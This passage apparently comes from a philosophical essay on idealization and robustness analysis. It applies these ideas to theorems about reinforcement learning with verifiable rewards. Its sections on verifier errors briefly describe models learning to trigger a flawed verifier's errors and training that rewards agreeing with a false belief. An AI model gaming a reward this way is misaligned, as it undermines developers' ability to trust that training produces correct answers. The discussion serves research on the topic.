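Most of the theorems so far have at least one premise that is false of every real training run. Groups are never infinitely large, training never finds the exact optimum, and no network learns each question in isolation. Such premises are idealizations, assumptions that scientists make on purpose even though they know or suspect they are false. Many do no harm. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, mention one that worked, treating the Earth as a point when calculating its path around the Sun, and one that failed, Einstein's static model of the universe. If the tracking premise is like treating the Earth as a point, a developer can apply a theorem without worrying about verifier errors, but if it is like Einstein's model, the theorem may lead them to the wrong conclusion.

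### Putting the complications back

Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. He had no vacuum, so he studied fall with as little resistance as he could arrange and assumed that a vacuum would give nearly the same result. In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin called simplifications like this, which make a problem manageable, "Galilean idealizations". Scientists justify them by de-idealization, putting a complication back and checking whether the result still holds.

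Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, works through an example by the philosopher John Norton. A body of unit mass falls from rest through a medium with friction coefficient $k$. Its speed after time $t$ is

$$v = \frac{g}{k}\left(1-e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \dots$$

The term $gt$ is the speed in a vacuum, and the later terms correct for friction. Suppose $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared and $k$ is 0.1 per second. After one second the vacuum formula gives 9.8 metres per second, about 5% more than the true 9.3. After twenty seconds it gives 196, but the true speed is 85. The body can never go faster than 98. Ignoring friction is therefore safe for short falls, and we can use the equation to calculate how short they have to be.

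De-idealization can proceed one premise at a time. McMullin's example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored relativity. As Luo and Chua recount, Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity a few years later. His version refined Bohr's energy levels and agreed with Bohr's model for slow electrons. It still treated the proton as having no internal structure, but it showed that Bohr's results did not depend much on ignoring relativity.

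Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object that scientists rarely start from a full description of the world and then simplify it, so they have no set of simplifying steps to reverse. Luo and Chua accept this, but reply that it is enough to compare the model with a somewhat more realistic one.

The objection has less force for training algorithms, because the code fully describes the algorithm. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a network's architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight and gradient. They see complexity, not hidden information, as the obstacle to theory. A theorist who leaves out GRPO's cap on updates can find its exact definition in the code and add it back.

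The true reward is different, because the code contains only the proxy. We cannot learn how often the verifier accepts wrong answers by analysing the algorithm's equations.

### Why scientists idealize

Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), classifies idealizations by their purpose. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, summarize his three kinds:

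- Galilean idealization makes a problem solvable, and scientists expect to remove it when their methods improve.
- Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference. For example, Boyle's gas law ignores collisions between molecules because including them would not change its predictions at low pressure. Better computers give no reason to remove this kind.
- Multiple-models idealization uses several incompatible models because no single one serves every purpose. The US National Weather Service gets its most accurate forecasts from three models that contradict one another.

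All three occur in the theory of RLVR. Mroueh's assumption that every round of training finds the exact optimum is Galilean. Rad and colleagues' equation is minimalist if they mean that $J$ is the main factor that determines whether a model improves. Mroueh's separate rounds and Rad and colleagues' continuous motion are also incompatible descriptions of the same algorithm. (The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that agreement between such models is valuable, a claim that belongs to robustness analysis.)

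Having a reason to assume a false premise does not make the premise harmless. If one theorist assumes a perfect verifier to simplify the algebra, and another does so because verifier errors seem unimportant, their proofs fail in the same training runs.

### What an unrealistic assumption claims

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions by arguing that scientists should judge a theory by its predictions. One of his examples was the hypothesis that leaves grow on a tree as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't try to do anything, but the hypothesis predicts where they grow.

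The philosopher Alan Musgrave replied in 1981 that Friedman had run together three kinds of assumption. "Assume there is no air resistance" could mean any of them:

- Negligibility: air resistance is too small to affect this ball's fall noticeably.
- Domain: the law applies only where there is no air resistance.
- Heuristic: calculate the fall without air first, and add the air later.

A successful negligibility assumption is true. The ball does meet air, but the assumption is only that the air makes no noticeable difference. If a domain assumption is false of some system, the theory does not apply to that system. A heuristic assumption is a step towards a theory, and its predictions are not ready for testing until the later steps are complete. Friedman's defence therefore works well for negligibility assumptions, but it doesn't justify applying a theory outside its domain.

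Musgrave also noticed that after a test goes badly, scientists sometimes turn a negligibility assumption into a domain assumption, which keeps the theory but narrows what it covers. Something similar happens if we reconcile Rad and colleagues' theorem with Llama's collapse by pointing out that the theorem covers only one question at a time. That is correct, but it means the theorem doesn't predict the model's overall score, which is usually what developers want to know.

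### Results that come from added structure

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, raised a different worry about models in economics. A good experiment isolates a cause by removing everything that interferes with it. Economists try to do the same with models, but they have few general principles, so they must add assumptions about who acts, in what order and with what information before they can derive anything. The result may come from these assumptions instead of from the cause under study.

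Neural network theory has a clear example. Theorists often let the network's width, the number of units in each layer, go to infinity because this simplifies the mathematics. They must shrink the initial weights as the width grows, and Simon and colleagues explain that the rate of shrinking determines the result. In the first version theorists studied, the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, and the network's internal features hardly change during training. If those weights shrink in proportion to $1/\text{width}$ instead, the features adapt to the data. Both networks are infinitely wide, so the conclusion that infinitely wide networks don't learn features came from the choice of scaling.

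Wen and colleagues' theorem has the same weakness. Its conclusion holds under the replicator equation but can fail under the ordinary softmax gradient, so it depends on a detail of the update unrelated to whether the reward favours correct reasoning.

### How large a group has to be

Wen et al. and Rad et al. both calculate advantages as if each group were infinitely large. Real groups often contain 8 or 16 responses. If 5% of a model's responses earn the reward, a group of eight has a $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ chance of containing no success and so giving no signal.

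The size of the resulting error can be calculated exactly. If $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group earn the reward, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is $s = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each rewarded response has advantage $(1-k/G)/s$, and multiplying this by the rewarded fraction $k/G$ gives $s^2/s = s$. If $\mu$ is the overall success rate and $a_+$ is the average advantage of a rewarded response, then $\mu a_+ = E[s]$. Since $\mu a_+ + (1-\mu)a_- = 0$, as before, the gap between this and the average advantage $a_-$ of an unrewarded response is

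$$a_+ - a_- = \frac{E[s]}{\mu(1-\mu)} = \frac{E[s]}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

An infinite group would give $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. A finite group multiplies that gap by $E[s]/\sigma$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any group of two or more. The average update is weaker but never changes direction. At a success rate of 5%, the figures are:

| Group size | Groups with no success | Gap, compared with an infinite group |
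|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 54% |
| 16 | 44% | 71% |
| 64 | 4% | 95% |

At a success rate of 50%, even groups of eight reach 93%. So assuming infinite group size is a negligibility assumption for conclusions about the direction of learning, although individual steps are noisier in small groups.

The premise of infinite groups can be harmless for other conclusions, but it is badly misleading about speed on very hard questions. As success becomes rarer, the formula for infinite groups predicts that the gap grows without limit, much as the vacuum formula predicts unlimited speed. In groups of eight, the gap can never exceed $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. If one response in a thousand succeeds, that is about 8% of what the formula for infinite groups predicts.

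### Treating the policy as a few types of response

A language model can produce a vast number of different responses to a question. The theorems group them into a few classes, such as right and wrong, because nobody could solve the equations for every response separately. Simplifying a problem to make it tractable in this way is called Galilean idealization.

Under the replicator equation, grouping responses into classes causes no error at any one moment, because a class's share grows at a rate equal to its average advantage. Errors appear over time as the mix of responses within a class changes. In the earlier example with three groups, merging the two wrong groups would hide the 1% that always passes the check and eventually takes over.

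Grouping responses is therefore harmless if every response in a class has the same chance of earning the reward, which random errors guarantee.

### The premise that sets the direction

Suppose half of a model's responses are wrong, and the verifier accepts 90% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones, so $J = 0.7$. In Rad and colleagues' equation with one right and one wrong response, the share of wrong responses initially falls at a rate of about 0.088 times the step size. Swapping the two acceptance rates leaves the average reward at 0.55 and its standard deviation at about 0.50, but $J$ becomes $-0.7$ and the share of wrong responses initially rises at the same rate. The rewards recorded at that moment would therefore not distinguish the two runs.

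The tracking premise is therefore a domain assumption. Rad and colleagues' theorem holds without this premise, because it covers positive, zero and negative $J$. But anyone who uses the theorem to conclude that training will make right answers more common must assume that $J$ is positive and stays positive.

The stronger assumption of a perfect verifier combines a domain assumption, that $J$ is positive, with a simplification, that $J$ equals 1. The first sets the direction of training, and the second mostly affects its speed if errors are random. So the claim that "no verifier is perfect, but the theorem still roughly applies" can be reasonable for a verifier with a few random errors. It doesn't cover a verifier with negative $J$, or one whose errors a model can learn to trigger.

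Applying these tests to the main premises gives the following classification:

| Premise | Effect of dropping it | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely large groups | Learning slows, especially on hard questions, but keeps its direction | Negligible for direction |
| Exact optimum in each round (Mroueh) | Small departures do limited harm if their total stays small | Negligible within limits |
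| A few types of response | No change of direction if errors are random, but possibly a reversal if they are systematic | Tractability |
| Replicator equation, in the repaired version of Wen and colleagues' theorem | Correct reasoning can become less common despite positive advantages | Added structure |
| Each question learned separately | Unknown, because these theorems do not model shared parameters | Heuristic |
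| Random errors | Wrong responses can take over even if $J$ is positive at the start | Domain |
| Tracking: $J > 0$ for answers, $\alpha > \beta$ for reasoning | The predicted direction reverses | Domain |

### The case against a false tracking premise

The classification supports an argument about any run in which the tracking premise is false:

1. An idealization is harmless to a conclusion only if replacing it with the truth would leave the conclusion nearly unchanged.
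2. Replacing a positive $J$ with a negative one reverses the conclusion that training makes right answers more common.
3. So the tracking premise is not a harmless idealization in a run where $J$ is negative.
4. So a developer who uses the theorem to predict what a run will do needs separate evidence that $J$ is positive in that run.

The first step is close to a definition by the philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, quoted in Rice (2019), *Models Don't Decompose That Way*. They call an idealization harmless if correcting it "wouldn't make much difference" to the predicted value. The second step follows from the equation. The same argument works for reasoning, with $\alpha - \beta$ in place of $J$ and the replicator equation as an extra premise.

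Training can improve a model even when tracking fails, and the argument is consistent with this. For example, Qwen improved even with random rewards, for which $J$ is zero. But the theorem doesn't explain that improvement, and someone who had assumed a positive $J$ would have predicted it for the wrong reason.

### Explaining how learning could work

One reply to this argument is that a model can be useful without describing any real system. Rohwer and Rice illustrate this with the Hawk-Dove game. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used the game in 1973 to study why animals of the same species often hold back in fights. At the time, biologists commonly explained this restraint by its benefit to the species.

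In the game, a Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats, and a Dove displays but retreats if attacked. Winning adds $V$ to a player's payoff and injury subtracts $C$. When two Hawks meet, each gets $(V-C)/2$ on average. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets $V$ and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get $V/2$ each on average. If $C$ is greater than $V$, a lone Dove among Hawks does better than they do, because it gets zero while they lose on average. The population then settles where a fraction $V/C$ are Hawks, which is half when $V = 2$ and $C = 4$.

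The population in the model is infinite, reproduces asexually and pairs off at random. The model shows that selection among individuals could produce restraint, which removes an apparent conflict between theory and observation. According to Rohwer and Rice, it was never meant to describe the fights of any real species. They call such a model explanatory, although it does not explain how restraint evolved in any particular species.

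The training theorems can also show how something puzzling is possible. It is puzzling that rewarding only final answers could improve reasoning, and the repaired version of Wen and colleagues' theorem shows one way this could happen. Correct chains reach right answers more often than incorrect chains do, so the update makes correct chains more probable. This explanation is a contribution even if nobody has measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in any model.

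However, the Hawk-Dove game has its own domain assumption. If $V$ is greater than $C$, Hawks do better than Doves against every opponent, and restraint disappears. A biologist using the game to explain why stags hold back would have to show that a stag loses more from injury than it gains from winning. Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that when a highly simplified model's link to the real system is in doubt, the model explains only how something is possible, and that evidence for the link has to come from outside the model. This reply therefore defends the theorem as an account of how learning could work, but not as a prediction about a particular run.

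### Idealizations that aid understanding

A second reply is that false premises can improve understanding. According to Michael Strevens, whom Rohwer and Rice quote, an idealized model has one part that describes the factors that make a difference to the outcome, and a false part used to point out factors that make no difference. Physicists learn from Boyle's law, for example, that they can ignore collisions in a low-pressure gas.

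Strevens's account fits the premise of infinite group size very well, because that premise indicates that the direction of learning doesn't depend on group size. But the account doesn't support a false tracking premise, because $J$ makes a difference to the outcome and so belongs to the part of the model that has to be accurate.

Angela Potochnik goes further. According to Luo and Chua, she argues that many idealizations are permanent and unchecked because scientists don't aim to remove them or control their influence. This probably describes much theoretical work on RLVR, where many authors assume a perfect verifier for convenience and never revisit the assumption. But Rice notes that Potochnik also requires an explanation to include every factor that significantly influences the probability of the outcome. For random errors, $J$ is clearly such a factor. Luo and Chua also point out that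 scientists who keep an idealization for practical reasons must still justify the conclusions they draw from it.

### Can premises be sorted one at a time?

Rice's own view casts doubt on the classification itself, because he argues that many of the best scientific models don't divide into accurate parts that produce the results and harmless inaccurate parts. One of his examples is the ideal gas law, whose derivation assumes that molecules don't interact and that their velocities are statistically independent. The derivation's statistical methods rely on these assumptions, so removing them leaves no accurate part of the model from which to derive the law.

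Idealizations can also distort factors that matter. The Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics predicts that two versions of a gene with frequencies $p$ and $q$ will produce the three possible genotypes in proportions $p^2$, $2pq$ and $q^2$. It assumes an infinite population with random mating and no selection. Rice points out that the model leaves out chance, which affects gene frequencies in every real population. He concludes that such models are "holistic distortions", whose assumptions cannot be assessed separately.

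Some premises of the training theorems can be separated from the rest, and Rice accepts that this can happen. The calculation for finite groups, for example, replaces one assumption and leaves the others unchanged. Luo and Chua make a similar point about gases. The van der Waals equation adds one constant for the attraction between molecules and another for their volume, and it becomes the ideal gas law as both constants approach zero. Though still idealized, the equation shows that the simpler law works best at low pressure and high temperature.

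Other premises depend on one another, as Rice would expect. Rad and colleagues' simplest model has only one wrong response, so the verifier cannot treat some wrong responses differently from others, and the premise of random errors is automatically true. A theorist who tested that premise inside this model would always find it harmless, and could discover the danger only by adding more responses and systematic errors together. The effect of the choice of update rule also depends on the number of responses. The softmax gradient and the replicator equation give the same direction of change when there is one right and one wrong response, but can give different directions when there are many.

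This is a good reason to vary premises together and not to rely on the table for untested combinations, but it is a weaker objection to the argument about tracking. Rice justifies distorted models by universality, which means that very different systems can show the same large-scale behaviour, as fluids and magnets do near their critical points. He thinks the ideal gas law can explain how pressure depends on temperature even though it misdescribes the molecules.

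If a training theorem is useful in this way, it correctly describes how the outcome of training depends on $J$. Rad and colleagues' experiments on code are some evidence that real networks show the same dependence when errors are random. Egashira and colleagues' experiments show that it doesn't hold for all systematic errors, since training succeeded with a verifier whose $J$ began close to zero. Even where the dependence holds, a developer needs to know $J$ to predict the outcome, just as a physicist needs to know the temperature to predict the pressure from the ideal gas law.

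### The standing of idealized theory in 2026

Machine learning researchers disagree about how much idealized theory has achieved, but they hold it to similar standards. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they count solvable simplified models and infinite limits among the evidence. They want the theory to make quantitative predictions, rest on well-tested assumptions, and come with a statement of where it breaks down.

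Simon and colleagues' best practical example concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. The theory of infinitely wide networks implies a way to scale the learning rate with width, so developers can find a good rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths. An idealization can therefore work better than its known justification explains, but developers know this one does because researchers tested it on real networks.

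Theory has made less progress on reinforcement learning. As part of an open problem, Simon and colleagues ask whether solvable models that capture more of a real network's behaviour could be useful there. They also concede that theory still plays little role in the everyday practice of deep learning.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) is more critical in *Position*, arguing that theorems about idealized limits rarely predict anything researchers could observe in a real model, so experiments can't refute them. He calls this the "transfer gap". He asks theorists to state a signature, a measurable pattern that should appear if their idea is right, and to test for it with an experiment that includes a case where the pattern should be absent. For example, the first theory of infinitely wide networks predicts that a real network should behave like a simple linearized version of itself early in training, and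 researchers who compared the two found that it did.

Rad and colleagues' experiment meets this standard fairly well. They predicted a sign for each verifier and included one with $J = 0$, for which the model should not improve. Wen and colleagues' experiments meet it less well because they never compared $\alpha$ with $\beta$, so could not show that reasoning improves where $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ and deteriorates where it is smaller.

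Diaz-Rodriguez accepts a pattern that appears on average, with some exceptions. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether an idea has merit, but too lenient for predicting a particular run. For example, noise affected El Mansouri and colleagues' two models very differently at the same $J$.

Reviewers seem to want theorists to examine their premises too. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), a set of research tools based on machine learning conference outcomes, lists among reviewers' stated expectations that authors show which real settings satisfy a new or weakened assumption, instead of adopting it because it "lets the proof go through". Wen and colleagues' appeal to the logic that models learn from their initial training makes it plausible that $\alpha > \beta$ on many questions, but does not identify where the inequality fails.

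## Robustness analysis: what agreement between theorems shows

Several theorems conclude that training makes right answers more common, but they simplify training in different ways. For example, Mroueh solves for the exact optimum in each round, while Rad and colleagues treat training as continuous motion. If such theorems agree, their conclusion probably doesn't depend on any one simplification, but their agreement may not be evidence that training will work in a real run. Checking whether a result survives changes to a model's assumptions is called robustness analysis, and philosophers have debated for decades how much such agreement shows.

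### Models that share a core

The idea comes from population biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) guessed that a faithful model of a living population would need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations. Each parameter might take a lifetime to measure, and no one would be able to interpret the solutions. Biologists therefore use simpler models with some false assumptions, and they can't always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications.

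Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. When such models led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One of his examples is the theorem that species evolve to tolerate a broader range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. He derived it from a model with two kinds of environment, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that includes genes.

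He also gave an example that fails the test. A standard equation for a population of size $x$ is $dx/dt = rx(K-x)/K$, where $r$ is the growth rate and $K$ is the number the environment can support. It implies that a higher $r$ leads to a smaller average population, because it also speeds up the crash whenever the population exceeds $K$. But adding a term $-px$ for deaths from predators can reverse this result. For a constant $K$, the population then settles at $K(1-p/r)$. With $K = 100$ and $p = 0.2$, raising $r$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the population from 60 to 80.

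### From agreement to a conditional statement

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, described the procedure more exactly, using models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

Prey grow at rate $r$, predators die at rate $m$, $a$ is the capture rate, and $b$ measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. Both populations oscillate, with averages of $m/(ab)$ prey and $r/a$ predators. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so on average there are more prey and fewer predators. For example, if $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.5$, $r = 1$ and $m = 0.5$, the averages are 10 prey and 10 predators. If the pesticide changes $r$ to 0.8 and $m$ to 0.7, the averages become 14 prey and 8 predators.

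This result, the Volterra principle, still holds after changes that remove other features of the model. If the environment can support only 50 prey, the endless oscillations disappear, but the same pesticide still raises the prey population from 10 to 14 and lowers the predator population from 8 to about 6. The principle also holds if there is a limit on how much each predator can eat.

Weisberg divides robustness analysis into four steps:

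1. Find a result that a varied group of models shares.
2. Find the common structure that produces the result in each model.
3. Interpret the mathematics as a claim about real systems.
4. Find out which changes break the link between structure and result.

Robustness analysis produces a conditional statement that, other things equal, a system with the common structure will show the result. For the Volterra principle, the common structure is that the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. To apply the principle to a particular lake, an ecologist must still show that the lake has this structure and that nothing else overrides its effect.

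Weisberg thinks our confidence in the conditional comes from past success in representing systems of this kind with equations of this kind, which he calls low-level confirmation. He does not think that agreement confirms it. Theorists of training have plenty of low-level confirmation for policies and rewards, which are already mathematical objects inside the software, but none for the relation between reward and correctness, which the software doesn't contain.

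### Can false models support a conclusion?

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993. If every model in a group implies result $R$, and we know that one of the models is true, then $R$ is true. But if we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement gives us no reason to believe $R$, because it may reflect something the models share rather than something about the world. Wüthrich (2017), in *Robustness, Evidence, and Uncertainty*, quotes a similar complaint from Nancy Cartwright about economists who get the same answer from many equations. If they have tried thirty and the true one is the thirty-first, she argues, they have learned nothing from the first thirty.

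Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a model isn't simply true or false, because it has parts. Let $C$ be the core that all the models share and let $V_1, V_2, \dots$ be the simplifications that vary. Robustness analysis shows that

$$(C \text{ and } V_1) \Rightarrow R, \qquad (C \text{ and } V_2) \Rightarrow R, \qquad \dots$$

If the list of simplifications covers every possibility, one of them must be true, so $C$ alone implies $R$. If the list is incomplete, a wider range of simplifications still gives more confidence that $C$ implies $R$. Levins added that we have strong support for $R$ itself only if we are also confident that $C$ is true.

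The calculation for finite groups in the last section is a good example of a complete list in training theory. It showed that the average update keeps its direction at every group size of two or more. Every real group has some size, so the conclusion about direction needs no assumption about group size. Gareth Fuller and Armin Schulz defend this kind of robustness analysis in *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021), for cases where the idealizations cover the space of possibilities in a specific way.

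Such cases also escape a dilemma that Odenbaugh poses in *Robustness Redux*. If we replace a worrying idealization with a true assumption, we didn't need robustness analysis, and if we replace it with another idealization, we still have something to worry about. When the list of alternatives is complete, we know that one of them is true without knowing which.

### Which assumptions to vary

In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) distinguish three kinds of assumption. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism under study. Galilean assumptions (a narrower use of the term than McMullin's) leave out other causes. Tractability assumptions serve only to make the mathematics solvable. In their view, a result that depends on a tractability assumption is suspect, whereas one that depends on a Galilean assumption may reveal another cause.

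Kuorikoski and colleagues' main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Krugman assumed that a fixed fraction of goods melts away in transit, like an iceberg, so he didn't have to model a transport industry. Other economists replaced this with linear transport costs and changed the formula for consumers' preferences. Industry still gathered in one region when transport was cheap, economies of scale were large and firms had strong market power. But when economists added a cost for transporting farm products, which Krugman had ignored, industry stayed dispersed if that cost was high. Kuorikoski and colleagues interpret this as discovering another force that spreads industry out.

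We can treat the failure in Wen and colleagues' proof the same way. Their conclusion holds under one update rule and can fail under another, so the update rule is one of the causes of the outcome.

Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, doubts that all tractability assumptions raise the same concern. He thinks it matters more whether we know the true value of the quantity assumed. Newton's law of gravity predicts the planets' orbits wrongly if we change the gravitational constant, but this isn't a problem because the constant has one stable, known value. Robustness is important when several values are equally realistic, or when the value varies from case to case.

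By this standard, agreement across training algorithms does not matter much to developers, who know which algorithm they are running. Agreement across patterns of verifier error would matter much more, because these patterns vary from one verifier to another, and developers rarely know them in full.

### Do agreeing models count separately?

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova criticised this defence of robustness analysis in 2011. They argued that a group of models can't be used to identify a real mechanism until theorists replace the false assumptions with true ones, and that the models are rarely independent of one another. One of their examples is a theorem in economics that different kinds of auction bring in the same expected revenue. Theorists have derived it under many assumptions, but it fails if bidders' valuations depend on one another. They concluded that robustness analysis is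 a method of discovery, not confirmation.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that only reality could meet the demand to remove every false assumption. They agree that robustness analysis can't replace empirical tests, and that it is sensible only if the core assumptions are reasonably realistic. It improves the inference from those assumptions to a conclusion. They consider it largely a matter of terminology whether to call the resulting increase in confidence "confirmation".

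Independence is the harder problem. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement between models isn't evidence in the way that agreement between bathroom scales is. If several scales from different manufacturers all show the same weight, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong. The scales agree because the person's weight causes their readings, but nothing comparable makes models agree with the world. Models with the same core are also not independent in the way scales are, because once we learn that a core produces a result in one model, we have reason to expect the same result in the next. Harris also cites a related objection by Jonah Schupbach, that models usually share unrealistic assumptions, so if one is unreliable the others probably are too.

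The training theorems aren't independent either. El Mansouri and colleagues extended Mroueh's recursion, so their agreement with Mroueh is no coincidence.

Schupbach's own account, published in 2018, replaces independence with a different test: a new method of reaching a result adds support for a hypothesis if it rules out a competing explanation of the earlier results. For example, the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, which suggested that they might be alive. He then saw the same motion in particles of rock, which ruled out life as the cause. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of this account when the methods are models.

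Schupbach's account is a useful guide to the training theorems. Rad and colleagues get a result similar to Mroueh's from gradient steps, which suggests that Mroueh's result doesn't depend on exact optimization. Random verifier errors leave the direction unchanged, which suggests that the result doesn't need a perfect verifier either. These findings address doubts about the mathematics, but a theorem can't rule out that a particular verifier accepts too many wrong answers.

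### What the training theorems vary

| Theorem | Algorithm | Divides by standard deviation | Errors in the reward | Limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | GRPO, one gradient step | Yes | None for answers | None |
| Mroueh | GRPO, exact optimum in each round | Yes | None | KL penalty |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Same as Mroueh | Yes | Random | KL penalty |
| Rad and colleagues | GRPO, continuous gradient | Yes | Random | None, or KL penalty |
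| Standard theory of DPO | Fits raters' choices directly | No | None on average, though single choices are noisy | KL penalty, built in |
| Kwa and colleagues, light-tailed case | Exact optimum | No | Independent of the true reward | KL penalty |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Any | No | Any that leave a positive correlation | Chi-squared divergence |

All seven assume some form of the tracking premise. They also all redistribute probability among responses that the reference policy can already give.

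### A robust theorem about training

Put in Weisberg's form, most of these results support the following statement:

*Other things equal, if every correct response earns more reward than every incorrect response the policy can reach, training shifts probability towards the correct ones.*

"Reward" here means a response's average reward over the verifier's random errors, and the shift is relative to the reference policy.

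One short argument covers many cases. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor $f(r)$ that depends only on its reward $r$ and increases with it, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the reference policy is correct with probability $p$, the trained policy is correct with probability $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{E[f(r) \mid \text{correct}]}{E[f(r) \mid \text{incorrect}]}$$

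Both averages are over the reference policy's responses. The premise makes every value of $f$ in the numerator larger than every value in the denominator, so the last fraction exceeds 1. The odds of a correct response therefore rise whenever $p$ is neither 0 nor 1.

Mroueh's theorem fits because correct responses earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0. The comparison must be with the reference policy, because the success probability can fall from one round to the next, as in the earlier example. El Mansouri and colleagues' theorem fits if $J$ is positive, since the verifier is then more likely to accept any correct response than any incorrect one. DPO fits if every correct response has a higher true reward than every incorrect one.

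The word "every" is necessary because a version of the theorem that compared only average rewards would fail in the example based on Shapira and colleagues' result. In that example, corrections of a false belief earned far more on average than agreeing responses, but strong training still made agreement more common because a few agreeing responses earned the most.

Rad and colleagues' theorem needs separate treatment, because the ordinary softmax gradient also depends on how common each response is. Random errors rescue it, since they give every right response an above-average reward and every wrong response a below-average one. With other errors, the statement can fail. Suppose a model has these responses:

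| Number of responses | Correct? | Probability of each | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Yes | 0.001 | 100% |
| 1 | No | 0.2 | 80% |
| 500 | No | 0.001 | 0% |

Every correct response earns more than every incorrect one. But the average reward is 0.46, so the common wrong response is well above average, and its logit rises about 126 times as fast as that of any correct response. The share of correct responses falls from the first step. "Other things equal" must therefore include a condition on the update: either the factor depends only on reward, or the errors are random. (Egashira and colleagues saw Qwen begin to collapse and then partly recover when their verifier accepted "python" responses 80% of the time. The same effect may have contributed to the initial fall.)

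Wen and colleagues' theorem about reasoning does not meet the premise. A flawed chain of thought gets the same reward as a sound one if it reaches the right answer, so sound reasoning gets more reward only on average.

The last two theorems in the table show that the premise is sufficient but not necessary. In Kwa and colleagues' theorem, a bad response with a lucky error can outscore a good one, but the true reward still rises because lucky errors are equally common among good and bad responses. Laidlaw and colleagues also allow some wrong responses to earn full reward, but their guarantee no longer holds if the policy moves too far.

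Once we have the general formula, it no longer matters how many of its special cases theorists had proved. Ecologists are in a similar position with the Volterra principle. Harris cites Tim Räz's demonstration that the principle holds in a more general model, provided that the average populations equal their equilibrium values.

### Why agreement can't confirm the tracking premise

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the tracking premise is true of a particular run, and let $E$ be the discovery of a valid proof that uses this premise. Bayes' rule says how $E$ should change the odds of $H$:

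$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}\cdot\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The proof assumes that the reward favours correct responses, and its later steps follow from that assumption whether or not it is true of this run. The same proof is therefore available in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A developer who thought the premise had a 60% chance of being true of the run should still think so after reading the proof, and after reading six more like it.

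The argument concerns only the proof. If the theorists had chosen the premise because of measurements they made of the verifier's errors, their choice would be evidence for the premise, but the measurements would be evidence even without a proof.

A theorem can also make other observations relevant to whether its premises are true. Suppose the tracking premise has a 60% chance of being true, and the theorem's other premises hold, so a model is sure to improve if the tracking premise is true. If the model would also improve 80% of the time when the premise is false, seeing it improve raises the premise's probability only to about 65%. If it would improve only 10% of the time, the probability rises to about 94%. Qwen models that improve under random rewards are closer to the first case, so their improvement is only weak evidence about the verifier.

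Agreement between the theorems does support the conditional claim. The other theorems show that Mroueh's result doesn't depend on dividing by the standard deviation or on solving each round exactly, though a reader who had seen only that result could reasonably have wondered whether it did. Dropping the division therefore gives a developer no reason by itself to expect training to change direction.

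### Proofs and experiments

The philosopher James Woodward, whose classification Wüthrich uses, distinguishes the robustness of derivations from the robustness of measurements. The standard example of robust measurement is Jean Perrin's determination of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Perrin used thirteen methods, including studies of Brownian motion, radioactivity and moving ions. The assumptions behind these methods could all be true at once, whereas the assumptions that theorists vary in a proof often contradict one another. For example, an update can't be both a small gradient step and a jump to the exact optimum.

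Repeating a training experiment with another algorithm can provide evidence that another proof can't, because the result might have been different and each run includes everything the theorists left out, such as shared parameters. Egashira and colleagues found the same main pattern with two other algorithms and a larger model, which told them something about real networks. Experiments can also reveal disagreements that the theorems don't predict, as when El Mansouri and colleagues' two models responded very differently to the same amount of noise.

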